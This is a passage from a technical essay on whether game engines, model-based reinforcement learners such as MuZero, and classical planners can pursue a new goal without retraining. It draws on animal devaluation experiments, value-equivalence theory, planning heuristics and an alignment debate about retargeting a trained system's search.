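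A single figure from these tables is therefore weak evidence of how well an old network adapts. The result for transfer from ordinary to misère Hex on the 11×11 board is more reliable than most, because the run with reset layers gave a figure almost as high.

High transfer scores in Broken Line, where players try to make a diagonal line of a set length, may reflect draws rather than an exception to the failures in Hex. A network trained to make lines of five immediately scored 49.67% when the target changed to six, and the reverse transfer scored 47.17%. Another entry in the same table is 0.17%, which is half a game out of 300, so a draw must count as half a win. If lines of five and six are easy to block on a 9×9 board, two players who never beat each other would score 50%. With lines of three and four on a smaller board, the transferred networks scored only 5.67% and 19.33%.

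The work later grew into a journal article. *Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2024) summarises its tests on 150 pairs of game variants, with transfer tested in both directions and the same 20 hours of training and 20 hours of retraining. It reports many successful transfers and some negative ones, and plots the pairs with different win conditions separately.

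*General Board Game Concepts* (2021) attributes some failed transfers to differences in the games' goals or best strategies. It proposes describing games by the concepts they share and using those descriptions to predict which parts of a network will transfer. The policy might transfer when the value function doesn't, or only the internal features might transfer. The policy could plausibly transfer to the stalemate variant, at least in the opening. In misère Hex, the internal features seem the most likely part to transfer.

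### Engines that keep one search and many evaluations

People who build engines for chess variants have mostly settled on a separate evaluation for each game. CrazyAra, for example, plays Crazyhouse, which keeps checkmate as the goal but changes the legal moves by letting players put pieces they capture back on the board as their own. Tomašev and colleagues describe CrazyAra as similar to AlphaZero, except that it learned from human games first.

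Fairy-Stockfish, the engine family that competed in the Horde tournament, covers many more games. At startup, it can load its evaluation from a file as an NNUE, a small neural network that runs fast on an ordinary processor because a typical move requires recomputing only part of it. Users of PyChess, a website for chess variants, are instructed to download a file for each variant they want to play. The site credits one volunteer with training almost all of these networks.

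According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the original chess network trained on millions of positions that the engine had evaluated by searching to a moderate depth. If the variant networks are trained the same way, an engine must already play the new game passably before it can supply the training data.

Fairy-Stockfish can play under new rules without a trained network. Fairy-Stockfish's *Playing strength* claims that it usually reaches master level even in user-made variants that are new to the engine. A trained network makes it stronger in most of the popular variants. The owner of such an engine can therefore change the objective at once and accept weaker play, or train a new network to regain the lost strength.

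King of the Hill, one of these variants, is close to the game where a king has to cross the board. It keeps the pieces and moves of ordinary chess but adds a second way to win, by getting one's king to one of the four central squares. The release notes for Fairy-Stockfish list it among the variants in which a trained network brought a significant gain, but they give no figure. The gain is over a hand-written evaluation. A network trained on ordinary chess, which has learned to keep its king out of the centre, might do worse than either that evaluation or the network that replaced it.

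## Does a learned model of the world let a planner take a new goal?

In reinforcement learning, a *model* predicts the next state and the reward that will follow an action. A planner with a model could in principle take a new goal without further training, by predicting where each plan leads and scoring the results with the new reward. Psychologists have long tested whether animals can do this kind of planning. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model, shows why the idea is harder to apply to trained planners.

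### Rats and spoiled food

A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. An experimenter then removes the lever and makes the rat ill after it eats that food, so it comes to dislike the taste. When the rat gets the lever back, pressing it no longer delivers anything.

The test must withhold the food, because otherwise the rat could learn directly that pressing the lever now brings something unpleasant. Without the food, the rat can hold back only by combining two things it learned separately, that the lever brings this food and that this food is bad.

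Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, also had to rule out that illness makes rats press less in general. They gave every rat a second food, which arrived whether or not the rat pressed. Some rats then acquired an aversion to the food they had earned, and the others to the free food. They ran the experiment twice, once with the two foods on separate days and once with the foods alternating within each session. Both times, rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than rats that disliked the free food. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

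*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) models the procedure as a small planning problem. Pressing the lever and then entering the food tray earns a reward of 1, and doing only one earns nothing. After the poisoning, the food's reward is −1.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and we ignore later rounds. An agent that learns only values learns a value of 0.9 for pressing during training. It never presses while the food is changing, so the value is still 0.9 in the test, and the agent presses. An agent with a model predicts that pressing will put food in the tray and that the food is now worth −1. Its best option after pressing is to leave the food alone, for a reward of 0, so it has no reason to press.

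Adams found that rats stopped adjusting to the spoiled food after extensive training, and *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off* cites many studies that replicated this.

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explain the change with two brain systems. One stores values, and they associate it with the dorsolateral striatum. The other plans with a model, and they associate it with the prefrontal cortex. Looking up a stored value takes little computation, but learning an accurate one takes a lot of experience. Planning makes better use of limited experience, but it requires long calculations that introduce errors. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain relies on whichever system's estimates are less uncertain. That favours planning early in training and stored values later, once they have become accurate.

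Long training doesn't always have this effect. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), rats pressed a lever for alcohol. Drinking alcohol before the test made them press less than drinking sugar solution did, both after 50 training sessions and after at least 100. Between the two tests, some rats became less sensitive to the drop in the alcohol's worth and others became more sensitive, but the average effect didn't change significantly. The experiment lowered the reward's worth with prior drinking instead of illness, so it isn't a direct repeat of the earlier ones.

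If Daw and colleagues are right, an overtrained rat may still know what the lever delivers while its behaviour no longer depends on that knowledge. The same could happen in an artificial agent, so finding a world model inside it wouldn't show that the agent can take a new goal.

### New rewards and new routes

Researchers have since run a version of this test on people that separated changes in the rewards from changes in what leads to what. In one experiment, 58 participants each played 20 games. They watched sequences of three images that ended in a reward, and learned which starting image led to the larger reward.

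The researchers then showed only the later part of each sequence. In some games they swapped the rewards at the two endings. In others they swapped which ending followed which middle image. Either change made the other starting image the better choice, but the participants never saw the starting images again before saying which one they preferred. In a third set of games, the researchers changed nothing.

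An agent with only stored values would keep its old preference whether the rewards or the links changed, while one that planned entirely with an up-to-date model would adapt to both changes equally well. People adapted to both, but more to new rewards. Compared with the games in which nothing changed, preferences shifted by 1.33 standard deviations of the per-person differences when the rewards changed and by 1.19 when the links changed. Comparing the two changes directly gave a modest difference of 0.38 standard deviations, which is unlikely to be chance ($p < 0.01$). People also took longer to answer after the links had changed.

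The researchers concluded that people combine planning with a shortcut called the successor representation. It stores where each state usually leads, so it works for new rewards but not for new links between states. A second experiment, in which participants chose their own way through the rooms of a castle, supported this conclusion. Adapting to a new reward is therefore weaker evidence of planning than the rat experiments suggest, because an agent can do it without working through a model step by step.

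### Why an accurate model may still not be enough

A planner that knows which states its actions lead to can put a new reward into the Bellman equation and solve it again. A rat at a lever only has to plan two steps ahead to find the new solution. In a long game, the planner also needs leaf evaluations that suit the new reward. The Hex networks lost every time, even though they searched with the actual rules of the reversed game, which amount to a perfect model.

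A learned model may also leave out or misrepresent the parts of the world that matter only for the new reward.

### What MuZero trains its model to predict

AlphaZero receives the rules of the game from its programmers, while MuZero learns a substitute for them. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, describe its network in three parts:

$$z^0 = h(s), \qquad (z^{k+1}, u^k) = g(z^k, a^k), \qquad (\mathbf{p}^k, v^k) = f(z^k)$$

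The function $h$ converts the current state, such as a video-game screen, into a list of numbers $z^0$, which is the program's internal state. Given an internal state and an action, $g$ predicts the reward $u$ and the next internal state. The function $f$ then produces a policy output and a value output, as in AlphaZero. The program runs its tree search on these internal states, without consulting the game again until it has chosen a move.

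To train the network, MuZero takes a stretch of real play, feeds the same actions into $g$, and compares the outputs with what happened:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\big(\ell^k_{\text{reward}} + \ell^k_{\text{value}} + \ell^k_{\text{policy}}\big)$$

The reward target is the real reward. The value target adds several steps of real rewards to a search estimate of what comes after them. The policy target is the share of search visits each action received. No term in the loss compares $z^k$ with the screen that appeared, so the internal state only needs to contain what helps to predict rewards, values and policies. If a door in a game has never affected the score, the network can ignore whether it is open.

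This makes MuZero harder to retarget than AlphaZero, where a programmer can at least rewrite the terminal scoring. In MuZero's search, even the rewards come from a trained output. A programmer could replace that output with a new function of $z$, but if the new reward depends on the door, $z$ may not contain the necessary information.

### A model can be perfect for one reward and useless for another

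Leaving things out of a model can make sense when the network is small. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) argues that a model with limited capacity should use it to represent whatever the planner will use. In the paper's experiments, which included a small four-room maze and balancing a pole on a cart, models fitted for planning mostly led to better behaviour than models of the same capacity fitted to predict the next state.

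Their definition starts from one step of the value calculation. For a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that gives each state a number, let

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,A) + \gamma\,v(S')\big]$$

where $A$ is the action that the policy picks in state $s$ and $S'$ is the state that follows. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$ if they give the same result for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$. They may disagree about everything else.

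An example with a robot and a lamp shows how much they can disagree. There are only two states, lamp on and lamp off, and at each step the robot can wait or press a switch that always changes the lamp's state. In training, waiting earns a reward of 1 and pressing earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to wait forever, which gives a total discounted reward of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$ from either state.

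Now suppose the robot has learned a model in which the switch does nothing. The model predicts the rewards correctly, and its mistake about the lamp doesn't change either action's score, because both states are worth 10. Waiting scores $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$ and pressing scores $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$, as under the true rules, so the robot still plans optimally.

Then the owner changes the reward to 1 for every step that begins with the lamp on and 0 for every other step. The lamp is off. Under the true rules, the robot should press the switch once and then wait, for a value of $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. In the learned model, no plan turns the lamp on, so every plan scores 0 and the robot has no reason to press the switch. More training on the old reward may not correct the model, because the mistake never caused an error in the old values.

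The model was already wrong about some policies under the old reward. Take the rule "press if the lamp is off, wait if it is on". Starting with the lamp off, this rule is actually worth 9, because the robot presses once and then waits. In the learned model, the lamp never comes on, so the robot keeps pressing and earns 0. The error didn't matter under the old reward because the best policy was to wait.

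Grimm and colleagues also prove how quickly extra requirements narrow down the possible models. Suppose the rewards are known, and the model has to be right for $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent value functions. The number of transition probabilities that remain free is then at most

$$|S|\,\big(|S||A| - mk\big)$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. The lamp room has four transition probabilities to learn, one for each combination of state and action. "Always wait" and "always press" count as two independent policies. With only the old value function, 10 in both states, the formula gives $2 \times (4 - 2) = 4$, so nothing about the lamp is settled. The new reward has a value of 10 with the lamp on and 9 with it off. If the model must also be right for those values, the formula gives $2 \times (4 - 4) = 0$, and only the true rules will do.

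Training on several objectives can make a model useful for others, but the lamp room is unusually easy. In a world with a million states, by the same formula, it could take a million independent value functions to force the model to be exact.

Grimm and colleagues treat MuZero's training as a loose application of value equivalence, and suggest that it may work so well because it covers many policies and many functions. But *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) repeats that value-equivalent models can ignore whatever is unrelated to the task. MuZero's many functions all come from one reward, so we can't determine from theory alone how much information a trained model retains.

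### Testing MuZero on plans it would not normally choose

He and colleagues measured this in three tasks: Cart Pole, in which the player balances a pole on a moving cart, a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and the Atari game Breakout. They trained 30 agents on each of the first two and 20 on Breakout. For a sequence of $h$ actions, they compared the rewards that the real game paid with the ones that the model predicted:

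$$\text{error} = \Big|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_k - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k u^k\Big|$$

For the agent's own behaviour, the error was close to zero over a few steps and grew with the number of steps. The measurements stopped at ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout, which was as far ahead as the models had been trained to predict. Even within these limits, the models were not fully value equivalent for the policy that had supplied their training data.

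The researchers then tried every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other tasks, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The error was larger for less likely sequences. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. A search can therefore miss a good plan because the model predicts poor rewards for it.

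To see how this affects search, He and colleagues removed the other trained parts, replacing the value output with random play inside the model and giving every action an equal prior. In Cart Pole, the search worked to some extent, but much worse than the same search with the game's true rules. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely. When they restored the policy output, searching with the learned model beat the policy output alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than searching with the true rules did. In Breakout, it did not help.

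Besides saving time, the policy output kept the search among familiar actions, where the model was more accurate. In a Cart Pole test early in training, searches with equal priors strayed further from the agent's usual actions and had larger prediction errors.

Retargeting MuZero therefore poses a dilemma that retargeting AlphaZero does not. If the old policy output stays in place, the search may never try the moves that the new goal requires. Replacing it with equal priors would solve that problem in AlphaZero, where the rules are exact everywhere, but in MuZero it sends the search where the learned model is least reliable.

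He et al. kept the reward the same and measured unfamiliar behaviour under the old objective. A planner would have less trouble with a new objective that calls for familiar behaviour, and more with one that depends on something missing from the internal state. Their tasks were also small, and they caution that agents trained with additional losses could behave differently.

### New levels and new tasks

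In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) tested MuZero on two kinds of change. In Procgen, a set of 16 video games, the agents faced new levels with the same rules and rewards. In Meta-World, a simulated robot arm faced new tasks with new rewards, such as pushing an object instead of picking it up.

The model clearly helped on new Procgen levels. After training on 500 levels per game, MuZero scored 0.50 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). A similar agent that learned values without a model scored 0.36. Adding a model to that agent's training without using it to plan raised its score to 0.45, so some of the benefit came from better internal features rather than look-ahead. MuZero reached 0.57 with an extra loss for reconstructing the screen, and 0.64 with one for predicting its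 own later internal states.

The new tasks were much harder. The Meta-World agents trained on camera images from either 10 or 45 tasks, then attempted tasks with reward functions not used in training. The table gives their success rates.

| Training set and test | No model | MuZero | MuZero with image reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks: the same tasks | 85.2% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| 10 tasks: new tasks, no further training | 6.8% | 26.5% | 25.0% |
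| 10 tasks: new tasks, further training | 80.1% | 94.1% | 97.5% |
| 45 tasks: the same tasks | 55.9% | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| 45 tasks: new tasks, no further training | 10.8% | 17.7% | 18.5% |
| 45 tasks: new tasks, further training | 78.1% | 76.7% | 81.7% |

MuZero did better than the agent without a model on new tasks, but it still failed most of the time. A further 10 million steps of training, compared with 50 million originally, brought large gains. With 45 training tasks, however, the agent without a model ended up slightly ahead of standard MuZero. Agents trained from scratch on the new tasks learned more slowly than either, so the earlier training helped somewhat.

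The planner never received the new reward function, so the low scores don't prove that MuZero's model can't support new goals. The agents had to infer the task from what they saw, and during further training they had to discover by trial and error what earned a reward. They could have failed even with a perfect model of the robot arm, because they didn't know what to do with it.

Anand and colleagues suspect that this need to discover the reward could be the main obstacle, among several possible explanations. MuZero's short memory of only 15 frames would make the task harder to infer. They also suggest that the model may be inaccurate elsewhere because its training data came from behaviour aimed at the old tasks, and that its training signal may have over-represented features that mattered to those tasks. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The need to discover the reward fits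 best with the finding that image reconstruction made almost no difference before further training, because a fuller picture of the world doesn't help an agent that doesn't know the goal.

Agents had little difficulty with a milder change. In three more Meta-World tasks, they trained on some of each task's goals and were tested on others. Both MuZero and the agent without a model succeeded almost every time, so training on a range of goals seems to have been enough here, with or without planning.

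### Learning the model before anyone chooses the reward

One way to keep a model from fitting only the old reward is to train it without a reward. Anand and colleagues describe earlier work in which an agent first explores an environment with no task and learns how the environment behaves. The researchers then supply a reward function, and the agent uses its model to pursue that reward. In the lamp room, such an agent would press the switch to see what happened, so its model would include the lamp before any reward depended on it.

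An agent can also benefit from such a model without searching before every action. The Dreamer agents, which He and colleagues mention as an alternative to MuZero, train their policies on experience that a learned model generates. A programmer could score that experience by a new reward and train a new policy on it, without collecting more experience in the world. This would still be retraining, but it might take little compute. It would work only if the model's predictions included whatever the new reward depends on and stayed accurate for the new behaviour.

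Predicting the whole screen is the obvious way to retain more information. He et al. expect that models trained this way may generalise better when data are scarce, but they left the comparison to future work. Such a model can, however, waste capacity on visual details that are irrelevant to the task, which was the original argument for value equivalence.

The MuZero experiments date from 2021 and 2023, so their success rates are a poor guide to newer and larger world models. Size alone wouldn't solve the lamp problem, since a large network trained only on the old rewards, values and policies can still ignore the switch. To test a newer agent, a researcher would have to give the planner the new reward function explicitly and run the same search twice, once with the learned model and once with the true simulator. If both runs failed, the problem would be in the search or in the value estimates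 at its leaves. If only the run with the learned model failed, the problem would be in the model.

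## Are good search heuristics tied to one goal?

Even a planner that knows the rules and the new reward needs something to guide its search. AlphaZero and MuZero get their guidance from training on one objective. Classical planners, an older family of programs, compute theirs on each run from a description of the problem that includes the goal. In 2022 two alignment researchers, John Wentworth and Rohin Shah, disagreed about whether trained systems would learn to do anything similar.

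### A problem written as facts

Classical planning deals with problems that have one decision-maker, known rules and no chance events. *The FF Planning System* (2011) describes a planner, FF, that uses the simplest format for such problems. A state is a list of the facts that are true. Each action has *preconditions*, which are facts that must be true for the action to be possible, an *add list* of facts that it makes true and a *delete list* of facts that it makes false. The goal is a set of facts, and a plan is a sequence of actions that ends in a state where all the goal facts are true.

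Suppose towns A, B and C lie in a row along one road. A truck is in A and a parcel is in B. Every action costs 1.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive from X to a neighbouring town Y | truck at X | truck at Y | truck at X |
| Load in X | truck at X, parcel at X | parcel in truck | parcel at X |
| Unload in X | truck at X, parcel in truck | parcel at X | parcel in truck |

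If the goal is "parcel at C", the shortest plan has four actions: drive to B, load, drive to C, unload. This plan is easy to see with three towns and one parcel. But ten towns and ten parcels give about 260 billion states, so a planner needs an estimate of how many actions remain.

*Delete relaxation* produces a search heuristic by removing every action's delete list, the facts that the action makes false. In the relaxed problem, a truck that drives from town A to town B is then in both towns, and a parcel loaded into the truck is also still on the pavement. No action can undo anything, which makes the problem much easier. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) traces the idea to McDermott (1996) and to Bonet, Loerincs and Geffner (1997).

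$h^+$ is the lowest cost of any relaxed plan. Any real plan also works in the relaxed problem, so $h^+$ never exceeds the true cost and A* can use it to find a lowest-cost plan. Computing $h^+$ is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large problem, so planners approximate it.

### The same procedure with another goal

One approximation is the *additive heuristic*. *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* (2021) gives a formula that comes to

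$$h^{\text{add}}(s,G)=\sum_{p\in G} c_s(p),\qquad c_s(p)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } p \text{ is true in } s\\[2pt] \min_{a}\big[\text{cost}(a)+h^{\text{add}}(s,\text{pre}(a))\big] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $G$ is the goal, $\text{pre}(a)$ is the set of preconditions of action $a$, and the minimum runs over the actions that add the fact $p$. A fact that is already true costs nothing. Any other fact costs as much as the cheapest action that adds it, including the cost of that action's own preconditions.

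For the truck in A and the parcel in B, the costs are as follows.

- "Truck at A" and "parcel at B" are true, so they cost 0.
- "Truck at B" takes one drive from A, so it costs $1 + 0 = 1$.
- "Truck at C" takes one drive from B, so it costs $1 + 1 = 2$.
- "Parcel in truck" takes loading at B, which needs the truck there, so it costs $1 + 1 + 0 = 2$.
- "Parcel at C" takes unloading at C, which needs the truck at C and the parcel in the truck, so it costs $1 + 2 + 2 = 5$.

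The estimate of 5 is too high by 1 because the sum counts the drive from A to B twice, once to load the parcel and once to get the truck to C.

If the goal changes to "parcel at A", all the costs above stay the same, and the planner only has to add one more. Unloading at A needs the truck at A, which costs 0, and the parcel in the truck, which costs 2, so the estimate is $1 + 0 + 2 = 3$. The true cost is 4, because the truck has to drive back to A, while the relaxed problem still counts it as being at A after it drives away. *FFRob* (2016), a paper on planning for robots, describes the heuristic as pessimistic when parts of the goal share actions and optimistic because it ignores deletes.

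Two other heuristics use almost the same calculation. The maximum heuristic, $h^{\max}$, takes the highest cost in each set of facts, where the additive heuristic takes the sum. It never overestimates, but according to *FFRob* it gives weaker guidance in practice. The FF heuristic collects the lowest-cost actions from the calculation into one relaxed plan and counts each action once.

| Goal | Maximum | Additive | FF | True cost |
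|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel at C | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Parcel at A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Parcel at C and truck at A | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

The relaxed plan also suggests what to do next. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) calls an action "helpful" if it belongs to the relaxed plan and can be taken immediately. With the truck in B and the parcel on board, the helpful action is to drive to C if the parcel is going to C, and to A if it is going to A. AlphaZero's policy output also suggests actions, but its suggestions come from training and would stay the same under a new goal.

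Papers usually write a heuristic as $h(s)$. *Scale-Adaptive Balancing of Exploration and Exploitation in Classical Planning* (2023) points out that this is shorthand for a function of the state and the whole problem, including the goal. A planner can therefore use the heuristic with a new goal, but it has to repeat the calculation in every state it examines, whereas AlphaZero did most of the computation for its estimates during training.

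### Tables built backwards from one goal

Some heuristics require most of their computation before the search begins. *New Admissible Heuristics for Domain-Independent Planning* describes *pattern databases*, which are built by ignoring some features of a problem so that the rest is small enough to solve completely. The planner stores the exact cost of reaching the goal from every simplified state in a table, then looks up these costs during the search.

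In the delivery problem, a pattern database might record where the parcel is and ignore the truck. A program can build it by working backwards from the goal.

| Parcel's position | Table for "parcel at C" | Table for "parcel at A" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 2 |
| In the truck | 1 | 1 |

If a planner kept the first table when the goal changed to "parcel at A", it would rate a parcel in C as already delivered. It needs the second table, which the same program can build. The choice of what to ignore may have to change too. A table that recorded only the truck's position would contain only zeros for either of these goals, because neither goal depends on where the truck is.

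Chess engines use *endgame tables*, which give the exact result of every position with a given small set of pieces. To build one, a program lists all the positions and marks the checkmates. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. It repeats this step until it can mark no more positions, and the remaining positions are draws.

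A table for king and pawn against king has fewer than 400,000 entries, and each further piece multiplies the number by up to 64. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Endgame Tablebases*, the size also depends on the metric, which is the distance the table stores, such as the number of moves to checkmate. So even two tables for ordinary chess can hold different numbers if one stores moves to checkmate and the other moves to the next capture.

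If stalemate became a win, the program would have to mark stalemates as wins along with checkmates at the start and then run again. That would take a small edit and some computing time, but nobody would have to work out how to play the new endings.

Computing time and storage are the main obstacles to building tables for larger endings. *FinalGen revisited* discusses FinalGen, a program that Pedro Pérez Romero published in 2012. It builds a table for one specific position with at most one piece per side besides the kings and pawns. Larger and faster discs have since extended the range of positions it can handle. FinalGen still builds every table for the ordinary win condition, but it shows that a general program can produce specialised tables on demand.

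### What would a trained system learn?

Wentworth's retargeting proposal assumes that a trained system will contain a search that accepts new targets. In the discussion under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Shah, of Google DeepMind, doubted that it would. Training favours systems that get good results from limited computation, and a system that can perform $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of its skill would lie in how it came up with them, and changing the target of the comparison might not change how it does so.

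Wentworth thought that Shah was picturing search as trying every plan. A* doesn't work that way, and the heuristics it needs can be generated by relaxation, which means dropping some of the problem's constraints. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which is useful for getting between any two points. Wentworth concluded that heuristics depend on the environment but largely not on the goal. He expected the same to be true of subgoals that help with many different goals, such as having money.

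Shah replied that he had meant to include A*. Retargeting it would mean changing the heuristic as well as the goal, and he called such heuristics "incredibly specific to the setting and goal". He also expected them to become more specialised as systems became more powerful.

They disagree partly because "heuristic" can mean two things. It can mean a rule such as "measure a straight line to the exit", which works for every exit, so Wentworth is right that it doesn't depend on the goal. It can also mean a list of distances to one particular exit, which does depend on the goal, like the list of values for the row of five rooms. A classical planner has the rule, while AlphaZero's value output is closer to the list because its only input is a position. Whether a trained system can take a new goal depends on which of the two it has learned.

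Shah then described two possible designs. In one, part of the AI system decides what problem to solve, passes it to a search subroutine along with a heuristic, and acts on the answer. In the other, the whole system is a single search for a single goal. Shah saw no reason for the single search to stay general, since training would use it for only one goal and could make it more efficient by adding heuristics for that goal.

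Wentworth had in mind something like the subroutine. He expected the search either to generate its own heuristics or to draw on a library of general ones. This surprised Shah, who had assumed they were discussing the single search. Shah asked why, if researchers could simply remove the part that chooses problems and put a fixed goal in its place, training wouldn't already have done that with reward as the goal.

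Wentworth answered that search is useful partly because it can call itself on smaller problems. Even if a system's final destination is always Seattle, its search has to accept Sacramento as a destination to plan the leg that ends there. Training could therefore produce a search that takes many goals even if the overall objective never changes.

Shah then conceded that a trained system could plausibly have this design, and he saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. He also agreed that his efficiency argument didn't clearly apply, and said that recursion was the main thing he had overlooked. He still expected real systems to be tuned to their training domains, with search playing a smaller role.

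The recursion argument works only when the smaller problems have different goals. In AlphaZero's search, every smaller problem is a later position in the same game with the same win condition, so training never requires a value function that accepts other goals. Even a search that uses subgoals is trained only on those that help with the main goal. A search trained to plan drives to Seattle might have useful heuristics for any town on the Pacific coast but none for Chicago.

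Wentworth also argues that training favours compact solutions, and that one general search with a way of generating heuristics takes up fewer parameters than many specialised routines. This is plausible for a system that faces many kinds of problems, but a system with a single goal needs only one specialised routine, which could well be smaller than a general search.

They also disagreed about people. Shah didn't expect it to be easy to retarget an adult human's search, even with full knowledge of the brain and the ability to edit it. Wentworth thought it would basically work, because people already take on all sorts of tasks at their jobs, though he expected the result to be very unlike a normal person. He added that most people spend most of their time acting on answers they worked out earlier, without using their general search much. The overtrained rats that kept pressing the lever after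 the food had spoiled may be an animal example of this.

### Could Stockfish collect pawns?

In *All of Mark Xu's Comments + Replies*, Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, argued that the best algorithms for an objective under a fixed computing budget basically can't be retargetable in general. His example was the chess engine Stockfish, which combines a search that can take a new objective with heuristics that only help it win. If its objective became to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever had, its evaluation of positions would no longer help, and somebody would probably have to recompute the endgame tables. Finding equally good heuristics for the new objective would take a separate learning process, and they might not exist.

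Taken literally, the new objective is too easy. Players can't gain pawns, so the most they ever have is the eight they start with, and every game gets the same score. A better version would be to finish the game with as many pawns as possible.

Under that objective, Stockfish's evaluation would still help somewhat, because it already penalizes losing a pawn for nothing. But it would also favor promoting pawns to queens, and each promotion would leave the player with one fewer pawn. The endgame tables would lead the engine to play badly where the quickest win begins with a promotion. So Xu overstates how useless the old evaluation would be, but he is right that the engine would need new estimates to play well. The networks trained on ordinary Hex are stronger evidence for his view than the pawn example, because they didn't win a single game when the win condition was reversed.

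Xu expects a good heuristic to multiply the speed of a search. If it reduces the moves worth considering at each step from 30 to 3, a search six moves deep shrinks from 729 million sequences to 729. He compares this to the difference between shuffling a list at random until it is in order and sorting it with quicksort, a standard method. For ten items, random shuffling takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average, while quicksort needs about 24 comparisons.

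Quicksort doesn't really support his conclusion, though. It exploits the structure of sorting problems to run far faster than random shuffling, but it isn't tied to one goal. It can sort by price, date or surname, in either direction, if the user supplies a different rule for comparing two items.

One commenter accepted that training would favour specialised heuristics for most tasks, but argued that such systems wouldn't be AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most intellectual work) and that most of the danger would come from AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued similarly that large networks trained on varied data learn techniques that also work beyond that data. Wentworth's original post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, likewise suggests that a system without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous. That could be wrong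 if a specialised system is powerful enough, since a program that could plan only cyberattacks would still be dangerous.

Xu answered that an agent can be able to pursue many goals without being equally good at all of them. People can take on almost any goal, but they are much better at climbing mountains than at playing Go, and they build specialised tools for things they do badly. An AI system trained to manufacture semiconductors would build such tools for that work. Xu thought it was "a huge ask" for the system to pursue human values as skilfully as it does its best task.

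Kokotajlo said that equal skill wasn't necessary. If researchers could retarget all the relevant systems, those systems could pursue human values inefficiently and still do well enough. This assumes that unmodified systems don't outcompete them. Xu thought even moderate competition would matter, because he expected an efficiency gap as large as the one between support vector machines, an older machine-learning method, and networks trained by gradient descent.

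Evan Murphy, another participant, thought Xu's argument was a good one against retargeting a finished system, but suggested another use for the same interpretability tools. If researchers could detect which goal a system's search was directed at, they could restart training with different settings until the system learned the goal they wanted. They might be able to stop each attempt early, as soon as the goal was stable. The heuristics would then develop for the right goal, but the repeated attempts would require extra training.

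### How good are heuristics that work for any goal?

Planning competitions are a good test of Wentworth's claim that general methods can generate useful heuristics, because the planners must handle many kinds of problems. Hoffmann's *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works* (2011) reports that planners with heuristics of this kind dramatically outperformed the rest in 2000. In 2004, 12 of the 13 competing planners that didn't guarantee an optimal plan used heuristics based on relaxed plans. These results are old, but the 2023 paper on balancing exploration and exploitation still lists the FF, additive and maximum heuristics among the notable state-of-the-art ones.

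Hoffmann also studied why relaxation works so well. He analysed 30 standard problem families, called domains, under the ideal heuristic $h^+$, looking for features that trap a search.

In 24 of the 30 domains, $h^+$ recognises every *dead end*, a state from which the goal cannot be reached. It can miss a dead end when an action uses up a resource. If the delivery truck had fuel for only one drive, it would be stranded in B, but the relaxed problem never deletes the fuel, so $h^+$ would still count a short route to C.

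A search can also get stuck in a *local minimum*, where every way out first raises the estimate, or on a *bench*, where the estimate stays the same. The delivery problem has a small bench. When the parcel has to go to A, the estimate is 3 at the start and still 3 after the truck drives to B, and it falls only when the truck loads the parcel. FF escapes by searching outwards from its current state until it reaches a state with a lower estimate.

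In 17 of those 24 domains, the number of steps needed to escape a local minimum has a fixed limit, however large the problem is. In 12 of the 17, the number needed to escape a bench also has a fixed limit. FF's search with exact $h^+$ values would solve every problem in those 12 domains in polynomial time, so the effort wouldn't grow exponentially with problem size. FF has to approximate $h^+$, but its approximation detects exactly the same dead ends, and Hoffmann found in experiments that it keeps most of the other good features in many domains.

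*Accuracy of Admissible Heuristic Functions in Selected Planning Domains* (Helmert and Mattmüller, 2008) compared heuristic estimates with true costs. In the domains it analysed, $h^+$ and sets of pattern databases whose values can be added together usually gave estimates proportional to the true cost. Without that addition, a pattern database's estimate could be too low by an arbitrarily large factor.

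If the truck has to take ten parcels from B to C, the shortest plan has 22 actions, made up of two drives, ten loadings and ten unloadings. A table that tracks one parcel gives an estimate of 2, no matter how many others are waiting, and the estimates from ten tables, one for each parcel, add up to 20. The relaxed problem gives exactly 22, while the additive heuristic gives 50 because it counts the drives again for every parcel.

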